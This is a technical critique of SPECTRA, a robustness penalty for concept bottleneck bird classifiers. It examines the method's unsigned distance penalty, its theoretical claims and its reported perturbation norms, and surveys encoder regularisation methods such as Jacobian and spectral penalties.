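Two details make the sweep hard to reproduce. Sridhar gives its range as 0.01 to 1.0, but the results include a run at 0.004. The training algorithm also has a step that adjusts $\lambda_s$ "if needed" after checking validation results, and Sridhar doesn't say whether any run used it. If one did, the weight reported for that run wasn't used throughout training.

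### Which samples the penalty affects most

Sridhar chose the logarithm partly because it gives diminishing returns for samples that are already robust. This is true only for distances above 1. The derivative of the stability loss with respect to $\rho$ has size

$$\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho^2},$$

which is 0.02 at a distance of 0.01, 0.2 at 0.1, 1 at 1, and 0.2 again at 10. A sample 0.1 from the boundary therefore has the same influence as one 100 times farther away, and a sample almost on the boundary has hardly any. Deep Defense's exponential has the opposite property: its effect is greatest for correctly classified samples at distance zero. The baseline model's reported norm of 0.46 is in the range where SPECTRA's penalty weakens as samples become more fragile.

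### A boundary that leaves the data

A larger problem is that $\rho$ has no sign. The following example, which is not from Sridhar's paper, isolates its effect. There is one concept and one sample from each of two classes. Class A has the annotated value 0 and class B has the value 1. The head predicts A below a boundary $s$ and B above it, so the distances are $|s|$ and $|1-s|$, and the summed penalty is

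$$P(s) = -\log(1+s^2) - \log\big(1+(1-s)^2\big).$$

The table compares it with three signed penalties on the same data. The signed sum is the negative of the total signed distance, as in the 2019 analysis of Deep Defense. The margin loss follows Elsayed and colleagues with $\gamma = 0.5$, and the exponential penalty follows Deep Defense with $c = d = 1$ but without dividing by the input's length. The optimiser minimises these values.

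| Boundary | Outcome | SPECTRA | Signed sum | Signed margin loss | Deep Defense exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 0.5$ | both correct | −0.45 | −1 | 0 | 1.21 |
| $s = 1$ | A correct, B on the boundary | −0.69 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.37 |
| $s = 5$ | A correct, B wrong | −6.09 | −1 | 4.5 | 54.6 |

SPECTRA's penalty falls as the boundary moves away from the data. The midpoint between the two samples, the safest position for a correct classifier, gives the highest penalty. Between the samples, moving the boundary away from one brings it closer to the other, so neither distance can exceed 1. Outside that interval, both distances can grow together without limit. At $s = 5$, sample B is on the wrong side of the boundary, but its distance of 4 still counts as robustness.

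Moving the boundary this way raises the class loss, but the head can limit the increase by shrinking its weights. Let the gap between the two class scores be $a(c - s)$, where $a$ is the steepness. With $a = 4$ and $s = 5$, the class loss on sample B is about 16. With $a = 0.01$, the scores are nearly equal and the loss on each sample is about 0.7. The boundary is still at 5, because the distance to it does not depend on $a$.

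The same holds for Sridhar's 15 species. A head that gives every species almost the same score has a class loss of about $\log 15 = 2.71$ per sample, and its boundaries can be arbitrarily far away. The stability loss has no lower limit, so the total loss has no minimum for any positive $\lambda_s$. Weight decay doesn't prevent this, because it also favours small weights.

Whether training moves in this direction may depend sharply on $\lambda_s$. Suppose the class loss starts at zero, every sample reaches the same distance $\rho$, and the head ends up scoring all species almost equally. The change lowers the total loss only if $\lambda_s \log(1+\rho^2)$ exceeds 2.71, which requires these distances:

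| $\lambda_s$ | Distance at which the change pays off |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about $10^{59}$ |
| 0.05 | about $6 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 0.083 | about $10^{7}$ |
| 0.1 | about $8 \times 10^{5}$ |
| 0.3 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 3.7 |

At the smallest values of $\lambda_s$, the required distance is too large for any realistic training run to reach, but a moderate increase in $\lambda_s$ reduces it by many orders of magnitude. This may explain the abrupt rise in the norm that Sridhar observes at around $\lambda_s = 0.083$ and calls a phase transition. The table does not predict the reported norms, because Sridhar's class loss did not start at zero and an optimiser follows the local slope, so it may stop in a local minimum or leave one early.

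Something similar has happened with TRADES, another defence, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. This training method balances ordinary classification error against a term for inputs near the boundary. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) describes a TRADES model with that term's weight set to 10,000. The model predicted "ship" for every image, which made it "completely robust but uninteresting".

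SPECTRA's models did not collapse to a constant prediction. Even at the largest penalty weight, their accuracy is far above the roughly 7% that a constant prediction would achieve on 15 equally common species. But the head could have stopped predicting some of the species. If one species has a constant far below the others and all the head's weights are small, the head misclassifies every bird of that species, and those birds lie far from every boundary. The head can still rank the other 14 species correctly, so the average norm could be very large while most predictions remained right.

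The norm in Sridhar's formula can also grow without any boundary moving, because the formula adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the margin before dividing by the length of the weight difference. Sridhar doesn't give the value used, but with $\epsilon = 0.01$, a margin of 1 and a weight difference of length 2, the formula returns 0.505, close to the true distance of 0.5. If every weight and constant in the head shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the true distance is still 0.5, but the formula returns 5.5.

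Signed distances, accuracy for each species and the size of the head's weights at each $\lambda_s$ would help distinguish between these explanations. Sridhar reports none of them, so the cause of the transition remains unresolved.

### The theoretical guarantees

Sridhar gives three theoretical arguments for the method, and none of them supports the conclusion drawn from it.

For a fixed encoder, the combined loss is not convex in the head's weights and constants, although Sridhar claims that it is, "ensuring convergence". A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. In the one-concept example, the penalty is −0.69 at $s = 0$ and $s = 1$ but −0.45 halfway between them, so it is not convex. More generally, $-\log(1+\rho^2)$ is concave in the distance when $\rho$ is below 1. The class loss is convex and can outweigh this concavity in some places, but not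 everywhere. With a steepness of 0.1 and $\lambda_s = 0.01$, moving from the midpoint to either end raises the summed class loss by 0.0006 and lowers the weighted penalty by 0.0025, so the combined loss is higher at the midpoint than at either end. Even if the loss were convex, convergence would not be guaranteed, because the loss has no minimum.

Sridhar also claims that expected robustness grows exponentially with $\lambda_s$, and presents this as the theoretical basis of the phase transition. The argument begins by rearranging the definition of the stability loss to get $\rho^2 = e^{-L_{\text{stability}}} - 1$. Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, then gives

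$$\mathbb{E}[\rho^2] \ \ge\ e^{-\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{stability}}]} - 1.$$

This is correct, but it only converts the loss that training achieved into a statement about distance and doesn't predict what loss training will achieve. Sridhar's published bound multiplies the exponent by $\lambda_s/(\lambda_c+\lambda_y)$, so the bound appears to depend exponentially on $\lambda_s$.

A simple case shows that this dependence is artificial. If every sample is at distance 1, the mean squared distance is 1 and the inequality above is exact. For the same head, the published bound is 0.03 with $\lambda_s = 0.083$ and 0.41 with $\lambda_s = 1$. With $\lambda_s = 4$, outside Sridhar's sweep, it is 3, which is false. The bound grows exponentially only if the stability loss stays fixed while $\lambda_s$ changes, and a theory of the transition would have to explain how that loss responds to $\lambda_s$.

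The penalty doesn't stop the head from becoming steeper, although Sridhar states that it controls the head's Lipschitz constant. Apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, multiplying the weights and constants by the same factor doesn't change the distances, as in the hawk example.

Support vector machines, classifiers that maximise the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, deal with this freedom by fixing the scale. They require every training point to score at least 1 on the correct side, then minimise the length of the weight vector. Elsayed and colleagues show that their signed margin coincides with a support vector machine when the classifier is linear. SPECTRA could use the same method because it has a linear head and measures distance from fixed annotated vectors. This would remove the incentive to move a boundary away from the data.

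## What a reported perturbation norm measures

SPECTRA's training increases the minimal perturbation norm in concept space, and Sridhar uses the same norm as the main evidence that the method works. The table gives the published results for nine values of the penalty weight $\lambda_s$. Attackability is a score that is high for birds close to a decision boundary. The last column, which is not from the paper, is 1 divided by the attackability, given as a range where rounding leaves more than one possible value.

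| $\lambda_s$ | Accuracy | Attackability | Relative perturbation norm | 1 / attackability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 72.2% | 2.196 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 1.736 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.075 | 73.3% | 1.189 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 0.507 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 0.070 | 14.30 | 14.2–14.4 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 0.004 | 236.07 | 222–286 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 0.000 | 4,249.58 | over 2,000 |
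| 0.300 | 54.9% | 0.000 | 49,129,937 | over 2,000 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 0.000 | 36,764,692 | over 2,000 |

### One measurement in two columns

In every row, the norm is the reciprocal of the attackability to within rounding, so the two columns report the same measurement. Sridhar nevertheless lists an 86% fall in attackability and a 625% rise in the norm as two separate reasons for choosing $\lambda_s = 0.083$. Both figures compare that row with the one above it, and they describe the same change, because when a number grows 7.26-fold, its reciprocal falls by 86%.

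The match also suggests that the norm column contains harmonic means. Sridhar defines a bird's attackability as the reciprocal of its minimal norm (plus $10^{-8}$, to prevent division by zero) and averages this over the birds, so the reciprocal of that average is the harmonic mean of the norms. But Sridhar defines the norm column as the mean length of the successful perturbations, which is an arithmetic mean. The two means are equal only if every bird has the same norm, so at least one column probably doesn't follow its definition. Sridhar may instead have taken the arithmetic mean of the norms and divided 1 by it to get the attackability, but the harmonic mean is the simpler explanation.

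Which model looks safer can depend on the choice of average. Suppose that every bird lies at distance 1 from the boundary on model A, while on model B 60% of the birds lie at 0.2 and 40% at 3. Model B then has the larger mean distance (1.32 against 1) but the smaller median (0.2 against 1).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 1.32 |
| Median | 1 | 0.2 |
| Harmonic mean | 1 | 0.32 |

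Model B scores better on the arithmetic mean, even though a perturbation only slightly longer than 0.2 defeats it on most birds. The harmonic mean gives the most weight to the birds on which the smallest perturbations succeed, which makes it a sensible choice for a safety measure.

A harmonic mean is also hard to inflate, because if the norms of $N$ photographs have a harmonic mean of $H$, each norm is at least $H/N$. Wah, Branson and colleagues report in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* that most species have 60 photographs, so 15 species have about 900. If the reported figure for $\lambda_s = 0.3$ is a harmonic mean, every photograph in that row has a norm above 54,000.

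Sridhar never explains what the norm is "relative" to. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also use a relative norm, but state that theirs is relative to the length of the input. If Sridhar divided by the baseline model's norm, the first row would be 1 instead of 0.46.

Some numbers in Sridhar's text don't match the table. In the text, the norm is "over 4,000" at $\lambda_s = 0.092$. In the table, it is 236.07 at that setting and 4,249.58 at $\lambda_s = 0.1$, where accuracy is 61.6%. In the introduction, attackability falls from 3.8054 to 0.0005, but the table's baseline is 2.196. A baseline of 3.8054 would correspond to a norm of 0.26 and may come from a different training run.

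### No distance in the concept layer can exceed 17.7

The largest values in the table cannot be minimal distances, though this argument is not from Sridhar's paper. Each of the 312 concepts lies between 0 and 1, so the Euclidean distance between two concept vectors is at most $\sqrt{312} \approx 17.7$.

If the head predicts at least two species within the cube, then for any concept vector $c$ in the cube there is another vector $r$ in the cube for which it predicts a different species. The straight line from $c$ to $r$ stays inside the cube and is at most 17.7 long. The prediction changes somewhere along that line, so $c$ is at most 17.7 from a decision boundary. This holds for any head, linear or not. Allowing the attacker to leave the cube cannot increase the distance.

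SPECTRA's heads predict more than one species, since even the lowest accuracy in the table, 46.0%, is far above the accuracy of a constant prediction. The norms of 236, 4,250 and 49 million therefore can't be the smallest distances that change a prediction.

A bird's norm can exceed 17.7 in one case, when the head never predicts its species anywhere in the cube. Sridhar's formula measures from the *true* species even for misclassified birds, and all of that species' ties may then lie outside the cube.

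Species that the head never predicts could not have raised a harmonic mean to the reported 236.07. Every correctly classified bird belongs to a species that the head does predict. For any bird of such a species, a straight line to a vector where the prediction changes to or from that species again crosses a tie within 17.7. At $\lambda_s = 0.092$ accuracy is 60.2%, so at least 60.2% of the birds have norms of 17.7 or less, provided that Sridhar measured accuracy and norms on the same birds. Their harmonic mean is then at most 17.7 / 0.602 = 29.3. If the column holds arithmetic means, a few species that the head never predicts could have raised the average to any value, but it would still not measure how far correct predictions are from failing.

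### Where the large values could come from

The pseudoinverse in Sridhar's Algorithm 1 is one candidate, because the 15-way tie it finds may lie far outside the cube. Even if Sridhar trained with the single-constraint formula, the measurements could have used the pseudoinverse, which is the algorithm's default output.

The small constant $\epsilon$ in the single-constraint formula may also explain the large norms, because it inflates the norm when training shrinks the head's weights. Under the harmonic reading, every bird must have a huge norm in the last rows, and this effect would explain why. It would also explain why the norm rises so steeply with $\lambda_s$, since shrinking the weights lowers the penalty.

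An undisclosed normalisation is less likely. Sridhar would have had to divide a true distance of at most 17.7 by 0.075 or less to get 236, and by less than 0.0000004 to get 49 million. Applied to every row, that last divisor would make the baseline's true norm less than a millionth, so the divisor would have to shrink from row to row. Dividing by the length of the concept vector, as in DeepFool's measure, makes the problem worse, because an annotated vector is usually longer than 1 and the true distances would be even larger than the reported ones. The definition of attackability also contains no normalisation, yet the two columns match.

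A programming error could, for example, have passed the head raw concept scores instead of sigmoid outputs. The predictions would then depend on vectors outside the cube, so their accuracy would not be evidence about the boundaries inside it. But the boundaries must still lie among the vectors that the head receives. A distance of 236 would require raw scores of about 13 on every concept, which is conceivable, but a distance of 49 million would require scores of almost 3 million.

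The published numbers can't show whether the computed steps are minimal, but a short test could. The test is to apply the computed step to each bird and check that the prediction changes, then apply only half the step. If the prediction still changes, the step was not minimal. The lengths of the head's weight differences in each row would show whether $\epsilon$ is responsible.

### How many concepts a norm represents

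A norm is easier to interpret when converted to a number of flipped concepts. Flipping $m$ concepts from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 gives a norm of $\sqrt{m}$. The baseline norm of 0.46 is enough to lower one concept from 1 to 0.54. A norm of 1.97 corresponds to about four flips, and 14.30, at Sridhar's recommended setting, to about 205. The value 4,249.58 would correspond to about 18 million flips, but the layer has only 312 concepts.

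The 312 attributes come from 28 groups, as Wah and colleagues describe. One group, belly colour, has 15 choices, so changing a belly from red to blue flips two concepts, a step of length 1.41. *Acknowledging the Unknown for Multi-label Learning with Single Positive Labels* (2022) reports that a training photograph has, on average, 31.4 attributes marked as present and 280.6 marked as absent. Two birds with that many attributes present and none in common differ in about 63 concepts, a distance of 7.9. Sridhar's recommended model would then need more than three times as many flips as turning one of these birds into the other.

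This makes even 14.30 doubtful, although it is below 17.7. Sridhar measures norms from the annotated vectors, and typical annotated vectors are at most about 7.9 apart. By the straight-line argument, a harmonic mean of 14.30 is possible only if the head misclassifies every annotated vector for species that together make up over 40% of the birds. The head's accuracy on annotated vectors isn't in the paper, so this can't be ruled out, but it would be strange for a model that classifies 70.2% of the test photographs correctly.

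Flips only give a rough scale for L2 norms, since the shortest L2 step usually changes many concepts slightly. For binary features, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests studying the L0 norm, which counts the features changed. For models with discrete attributes, *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) defines the distance between two classes as the smallest number of attributes in which a vector of one class differs from a vector of the other. The smallest such distance over all pairs of classes is the fewest wrong attributes that can make one class look exactly like another. This minimum depends only on which attribute vectors belong to which class, so training a head cannot inflate it.

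### Rescaling the layer changes the norm

The limit of 17.7 exists because a sigmoid bounds the concept values. When the head receives raw scores instead, as in the sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues, the values have no fixed scale, so the same perturbation norm can be a large change in one model and a small change in another.

The hawk example shows why. Suppose we multiply the encoder's outputs by ten, so that "curved beak" becomes 9 and "long legs" becomes 3, and divide all the head's weights by ten. The hawk score is still 1.5, the crane score is still 0, and the model gives the same answer for every photograph, but the distance to the tie has grown from 0.3 to 3. Changing the answer by altering pixels is no easier or harder than before, because the encoder's Lipschitz constant has also grown tenfold.

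The sigmoid changes distances unevenly. Raising a concept's probability by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6, requires raising its raw score by 0.41. Raising it by 0.019, from 0.98 to 0.999, requires raising the raw score by 3.0. A norm measured before the sigmoid is therefore not comparable with one measured after it, even on the same model.

Dividing the perturbation norm by the length of the input, as Moosavi-Dezfooli's group did, removes the effect of multiplying the layer by a constant, so both versions of the hawk model get a relative norm of 0.32. It doesn't remove the effect of adding a constant to every raw score and adjusting the head to compensate, which changes the vector's length without changing any prediction. Dividing by the typical distance between birds of different species would remove both effects.

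### Failed attacks and misclassified birds

An average over successful perturbations leaves out the predictions that the attack couldn't change, so a more robust model can have a lower average. Suppose that an attack may use perturbations of length up to 1, and that three bird images are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 from the decision boundary. The attack succeeds on all three, and the average is 0.6. If a defence then moves the last two images to 1.2, no prediction is easier to change than before, but the attack succeeds only on the first image and the average falls to 0.2. The average can also rise without any improvement in the model, if a weak attack misses the most fragile inputs.

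*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore says that an attack without a size limit should reach 100% success, because it can at least turn the input into a real example of another class. Evaluators should then report the mean or median distance. If they impose a limit and count longer perturbations as failures, they should state the limit. With a linear head, the closed form gives a finite step towards every rival class whose weights differ from those of the true class, so failures should be rare. Sridhar doesn't report how many perturbations succeeded.

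Misclassified inputs need an explicit rule too. *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (2024) defines the distance to the nearest adversarial input only for correctly classified samples. This avoids Sridhar's problem of treating a wrong answer far from the boundary as robust, but the averages for a model with 72% accuracy and one with 46% would then cover different birds, and the less accurate model's average may cover mainly the easy ones. Assigning every misclassified bird a distance of zero keeps the set the same for both models.

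### A longer perturbation is not harder to compute

Sridhar calls the norm "the attack's computational cost" and concludes that large norms make attacks computationally infeasible. The paper's running times contradict this. The number of operations is proportional to $K$ for the single-constraint step and to $CK^2$ for the pseudoinverse, where $C$ is the number of classes and $K$ the number of concepts. With 15 species and 312 concepts, the pseudoinverse takes about 1.5 million operations, which a laptop can do easily. Both counts are the same whether the norm is 0.46 or 49 million.

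Measured times don't follow the norm either. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed three attacks:

| Attack | Average relative norm | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1.0 | 20 ms |
| DeepFool | 0.20 | 110 ms |
| An earlier optimisation attack | 0.25 | over 4 s |

The attack with the largest perturbations was the fastest. On a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, DeepFool's average norm was only 0.023, but each image took 1,100 ms. An attack's running time depends mostly on the size of the network and the number of steps. Scionis and colleagues measure computation and perturbation size separately, the first in queries (forward and backward passes through the model) and the second in the chosen norm.

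Someone who writes values directly into the concept layer can enter 4,000 as easily as 0.4. A simple range check detects the 4,000, because any value outside 0 to 1 must be false, but the check works equally well on the baseline model.

### From concept distance to pixel distance

An attacker who controls only the photograph can change the concept vector only through the encoder. By the bound introduced earlier, a concept change of length $d$ needs a pixel change of at least $d/L$, where $L$ is the encoder's Lipschitz constant. Sridhar assumes that $L$ is finite, citing bounded activations, weight decay and normalisation layers, but does not measure it, and a finite $L$ can still be very large. No true distance in the concept layer exceeds 17.7, so the largest pixel change the bound can require is 17.7 / $L$, which is 0.18 if $L$ is 100.

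Sridhar also claims that raising concept-level robustness by a factor $\alpha$ raises pixel-level robustness by a factor of at least $\alpha/L$. An increase from 0.46 to 14.30 is a factor of 31. If $L = 100$, the lower bound would be only 0.31 times the original pixel-level robustness, so pixel-level robustness could fall by more than two thirds.

Even this weak promise can fail. Sridhar's theorem on robustness transfer states that if one concept change is longer than another, then

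$$\|\delta_x^{(2)}\| - \|\delta_x^{(1)}\| \ \ge\ \frac{1}{L}\Big(\|\delta_c^{(2)}\| - \|\delta_c^{(1)}\|\Big),$$

where $\delta_c^{(2)}$ is the longer concept change and $\delta_x^{(1)}$ and $\delta_x^{(2)}$ are the shortest pixel changes that produce the two. A two-pixel encoder has already served as a counterexample to the ordering this implies, and a similar encoder shows what goes wrong when someone compares two complete models. Let $h(x_1, x_2) = (0.1x_1, x_2)$, which is invertible and has $L = 1$, and start from a photograph whose concept vector is (0, 0).

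| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes when | first concept reaches 0.5 | second concept reaches 1 |
| Shortest concept change | (0.5, 0), length 0.5 | (0, 1), length 1 |
| Shortest pixel change | 5 | 1 |
| Pixel distance guaranteed by the bound | 0.5 | 1 |

Head B looks twice as robust as head A in concept space, and the factor $\alpha/L$ is 2, but head B is five times easier to attack in pixel space. The theorem requires the difference in pixel length to be at least 0.5, but it is 1 − 5 = −4. The lower bound is correct for both heads, and the error comes from subtracting one bound from the other as if both were exact.

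Suppose the encoder is linear and invertible, and let $\ell$ be the smallest factor by which it stretches any direction. A concept change of length $d$ then needs a pixel change of length between $d/L$ and $d/\ell$, so a model with a larger concept distance is certain to have a larger pixel distance if the ratio of the concept distances exceeds $L/\ell$. In the example, $L/\ell$ is 10 and the concept distances differ by a factor of only 2. SPECTRA's 31-fold increase would guarantee a larger pixel distance only if $L/\ell$ were below 31, both models had the same encoder, and the norms were true distances. None of these conditions is known to hold for a ResNet-18 whose weights also change during training.

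### Reporting a curve instead of a number

A curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size avoids most of these problems. For each size $\varepsilon$, it shows the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that no attack has overturned with a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ or less. Misclassified inputs count as failures at every size, so the curve gives the ordinary accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0$. If an attack searches for the shortest successful perturbation of each input, evaluators can draw the whole curve from one run by sorting the lengths it finds. A better attack can lower the curve but never raise it, because each length found is an upper bound on the true minimum.

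Reporting robust accuracy at a single perturbation size can mislead. In the earlier example, model A's robust accuracy is 100% up to size 1 and then drops to zero, while model B's falls to 40% at size 0.2 and stays there until size 3. Model A is therefore better against an attacker limited to size 0.5, but model B is better against one who can reach size 2.

Scionis and colleagues found that the ranking of defences depends on the perturbation size. When they moved away from the standard L2 size on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences shifted by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten defences shifted by at least two places under the L-infinity norm. Curves that cross beyond the standard size were rarer, with only one such pair under L-infinity.

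They also propose a single score for ranking defences, the Defense Optimality Index. It divides the area under a model's curve by the area under an ideal curve, which uses the most robust model in the pool for each image. The area under such a curve equals the arithmetic mean of the distances, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. The index therefore ranks models by mean distance and would place model B above model A, even though the curve shows that a perturbation just over 0.2 changes model B's prediction for most of the birds.

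Concept-space curves can be checked against a known limit. Starting from an annotated vector of zeros and ones, an attacker can set all 312 concepts to 0.5 with a step of length 8.8. Every bird then has the same concept vector, so the head can be right about only one species. From that size onwards, robust accuracy on 15 equally common species can't exceed about 7%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* applies the same reasoning to images. An L-infinity perturbation of 0.5 can turn any picture solid grey, so any reported robust accuracy above random guessing at that size must be wrong. A curve for SPECTRA at $\lambda_s = 0.1$ would have made the problem with a norm of 4,249.58 obvious.

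To make a concept-space curve interpretable, its authors need to state

- whether they measured before or after the sigmoid, and from annotated or predicted concepts;
- whether the perturbed concepts had to stay between 0 and 1;
- which attack they used, and for how many inputs it failed;
- how far apart typical inputs of different classes are in the same units.

None of this replaces a curve plotted against pixel perturbation size, with the encoder and head attacked together. That curve requires no estimate of $L$, and rescaling the concept layer doesn't change the true pixel distances underlying it. Sridhar's pixel-space evidence consists of two photographs, each attacked once at a single perturbation size.

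## Penalties and training methods that steady the concept encoder

Sridhar's penalty acts on the head, so it does not directly limit how far a small change in a photograph moves the concept values. By the earlier bound, an attacker needs a pixel change of at least $d/L$, where $d$ is the distance in concept space and $L$ is the encoder's Lipschitz constant. SPECTRA is meant to increase $d$. Other methods are meant to decrease $L$ by penalising the encoder's slope, limiting the weights of its layers, or training it on attacked images.

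Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that this movement matters for the predicted class as well as the explanation. They perturbed generated bird pictures and recorded how often a CBM changed its predicted species. These changes tracked the distance that the CBM's concept vector moved more consistently than the number of concepts that changed in the picture.

### The slope of the encoder

The Jacobian $J_g(x)$ of an encoder is a table of slopes with one row per concept and one column per pixel. A small pixel change $\delta$ moves the concept vector by about $J_g(x)\,\delta$. The largest factor by which the table can stretch any $\delta$ is its spectral norm, also called its largest singular value. The most direct penalty adds the squared norm to the training loss:

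$$L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda\,\|J_g(x)\|^2.$$

This controls the slope only at the training images, and a sigmoid can make that slope misleading. Suppose a concept's raw score is 6.9 and changes by 100 for each unit of pixel change. The sigmoid turns 6.9 into 0.999, where it is almost flat, so the slope of the concept value is only 0.1. If the slope stayed at 0.1, an attacker would need a pixel change of length 5 to lower the concept value to 0.5, but a change of 0.069 is enough. Penalising the slope of the raw score avoids this problem.

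### Self-explaining networks

The best-known gradient penalty for concept models controls something else. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed models of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x),$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the value of concept $i$ and $\theta_i(x)$ is its relevance score. The relevance scores do the job of the head's weights in a CBM, but a second network computes them afresh for each input. The explanation of a prediction is the list of concepts with their scores.

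Without further constraints, a self-explaining network could give two nearly identical photographs very different explanations. In the hawk example, the concept values are 0.9 for "curved beak" and 0.3 for "long legs". Weights of 2 and −1 give a score of 1.5, and so do weights of 0 and 5. If the network used the first pair of weights for one photograph and the second pair for its near-duplicate, a reader would conclude that the beak decided the first case and the legs decided the second.

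Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted the relevance scores to change slowly compared with the concepts. Their formal condition is that, near each input $x_0$, there is a constant $L$ with

$$\|\theta(x) - \theta(x_0)\| \le L\,\|h(x) - h(x_0)\|.$$

This is hard to enforce directly, so they reasoned from what would happen if the scores were constants. The chain rule would then make the gradient of the prediction equal to $\theta(x)^\top J_h(x)$, with $J_h$ the Jacobian of the concept encoder. Their stability penalty is the amount by which this fails:

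$$L_\theta = \big\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x)\big\|.$$

The product rule shows what the penalty measures (this step is not in their paper). The full gradient of $f$ is $\theta^\top J_h + h^\top J_\theta$, so subtracting the first part leaves

$$L_\theta = \big\|h(x)^\top J_\theta(x)\big\|.$$

The slope of the concept encoder does not appear in this penalty. A CBM with a linear head has constant weights, so $J_\theta$ and the penalty are both zero, however steep the encoder is.

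The penalty can also be zero when the relevance scores change. For example, the concept values might stay fixed at 0.9 and 0.3 while the scores move in a straight line from (2, −1) to (0, 5). The scores change by (−2, 6), and the sum of these changes weighted by the concept values is −1.8 + 1.8 = 0, so the penalty stays at zero even though the explanation has changed completely.

To measure stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched the neighbourhood of each input for the largest value of

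$$\hat{L}(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \frac{\|\theta(x_i) - \theta(x_j)\|_2}{\|h(x_i) - h(x_j)\|_2},$$

where $B_\epsilon(x_i)$ contains every input within $\epsilon$ of $x_i$. This is a local Lipschitz estimate, and because it comes from a search, the true maximum may be larger. They had already used such estimates in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018). There, LIME and SHAP, two methods that explain an already trained model, gave fairly stable explanations of a linear classifier. With a neural network, their explanations varied considerably between some neighbouring inputs.

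A stronger penalty made the relevance scores more stable on data about criminal reoffending and breast cancer, and self-explaining networks had lower instability estimates than all the other explanation methods tested. The search behind these estimates used gradients for the self-explaining networks but was less thorough for the other methods, with only 40 trial evaluations for LIME and 200 for the rest. A weak search makes a method look more stable than it is, so this difference favoured the other methods and cannot explain the result. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at the largest weight.

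The estimate can mislead about a concept layer's stability because it divides by the change in concept values. If an encoder's concept values start to move ten times as far for the same pixel change while the relevance scores behave as before, the ratio falls to a tenth, and the model scores as more stable even though its concepts have become less stable. The concepts in these image models also came from an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it) without human annotations, so there were no correct values to compare them with.

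### Limits on the layers

A penalty can limit the network's weights instead of measuring slopes at particular images. This bounds the slope for every possible input. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer with weight matrix $W$, the constant is the spectral norm $\sigma_{\max}(W)$.

The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far above the true value. For example, suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 3 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 3. Together they multiply both by 0.3, but the product of their spectral norms is 9.

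*Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* uses this bound to steady a hidden representation without touching the head. Its starting point is a lower bound on the pixel distance to a wrong class. With $d$ as the distance from the representation to the head's decision boundary, the bound is

$$\|\delta_x\| \ \ge\ \frac{d}{\max_{\|x'-x\| \le R} \|J_g(x')\|}$$

for adversarial perturbations no longer than $R$. (The paper writes $d$ as the length of the representation times the cosine of an angle.) This is the rule $d/L$ again, with the steepest slope near the image in place of the Lipschitz constant.

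Three simplifications turn the denominator into a cheap penalty. The researchers replaced the maximum over the neighbourhood with the slope at $x$ itself, bounded that slope by the product of the layers' spectral norms, and penalised the sum of squares instead of the product:

$$\frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_{l=1}^{n-1} \sigma_{\max}^2\big(W^{(l)}\big).$$

The sum leaves out layer $n$, the head. An older penalty includes the head, and on the simplest test problem that penalty mostly shrank the head and failed to control the representation.

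They trained each model from several random starting points and measured distances with the Tangent Attack, which searches for a short perturbation using only the model's predicted classes. On handwritten digits, penalising every layer except the head produced larger distances and a smaller loss of accuracy than penalising every layer. The advantage remained when they discarded the head and trained a new one on the fixed representation, which is close to sequential training of a CBM. On CIFAR-10, the two penalties performed about equally well with a ResNet-18, and most of the gain came from images that had been close to a boundary.

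The timing of the penalty affected robustness in a network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. All the variants reached 96% accuracy, but the most robust one used the penalty only during pretraining. Adding a penalty only during fine-tuning usually reduced robustness. The encoders of Koh and colleagues and of Sridhar also start from networks pretrained on ImageNet, so a penalty added when the concepts are introduced may come too late. This is a guess, because the ImageNet-to-CIFAR-10 experiments didn't use a concept layer.

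A network can also lower the spectral penalty by shrinking its whole representation, and the researchers acknowledge that a head can compensate for the rescaling. Concept annotations make this harder because the concept loss rises if the encoder stops producing values near 0 and 1.

### Keeping the limit from becoming too tight

Annotations also set a minimum for the encoder's Lipschitz constant. Suppose two photographs are 100 apart in pixel space and their annotated vectors are 7.9 apart. An encoder that matches both annotations must have a constant of at least 0.079, so a limit below that value forces errors. This minimum is low, but photographs that look alike and have different annotations raise it.

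*Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (Losch, Stutz and colleagues, 2023) argues that many Lipschitz methods push the constant too low, which makes the decision function too smooth to fit the data and reduces accuracy. A certificate doesn't require a small constant, because a steep function can still be certified if its scores are far enough apart.

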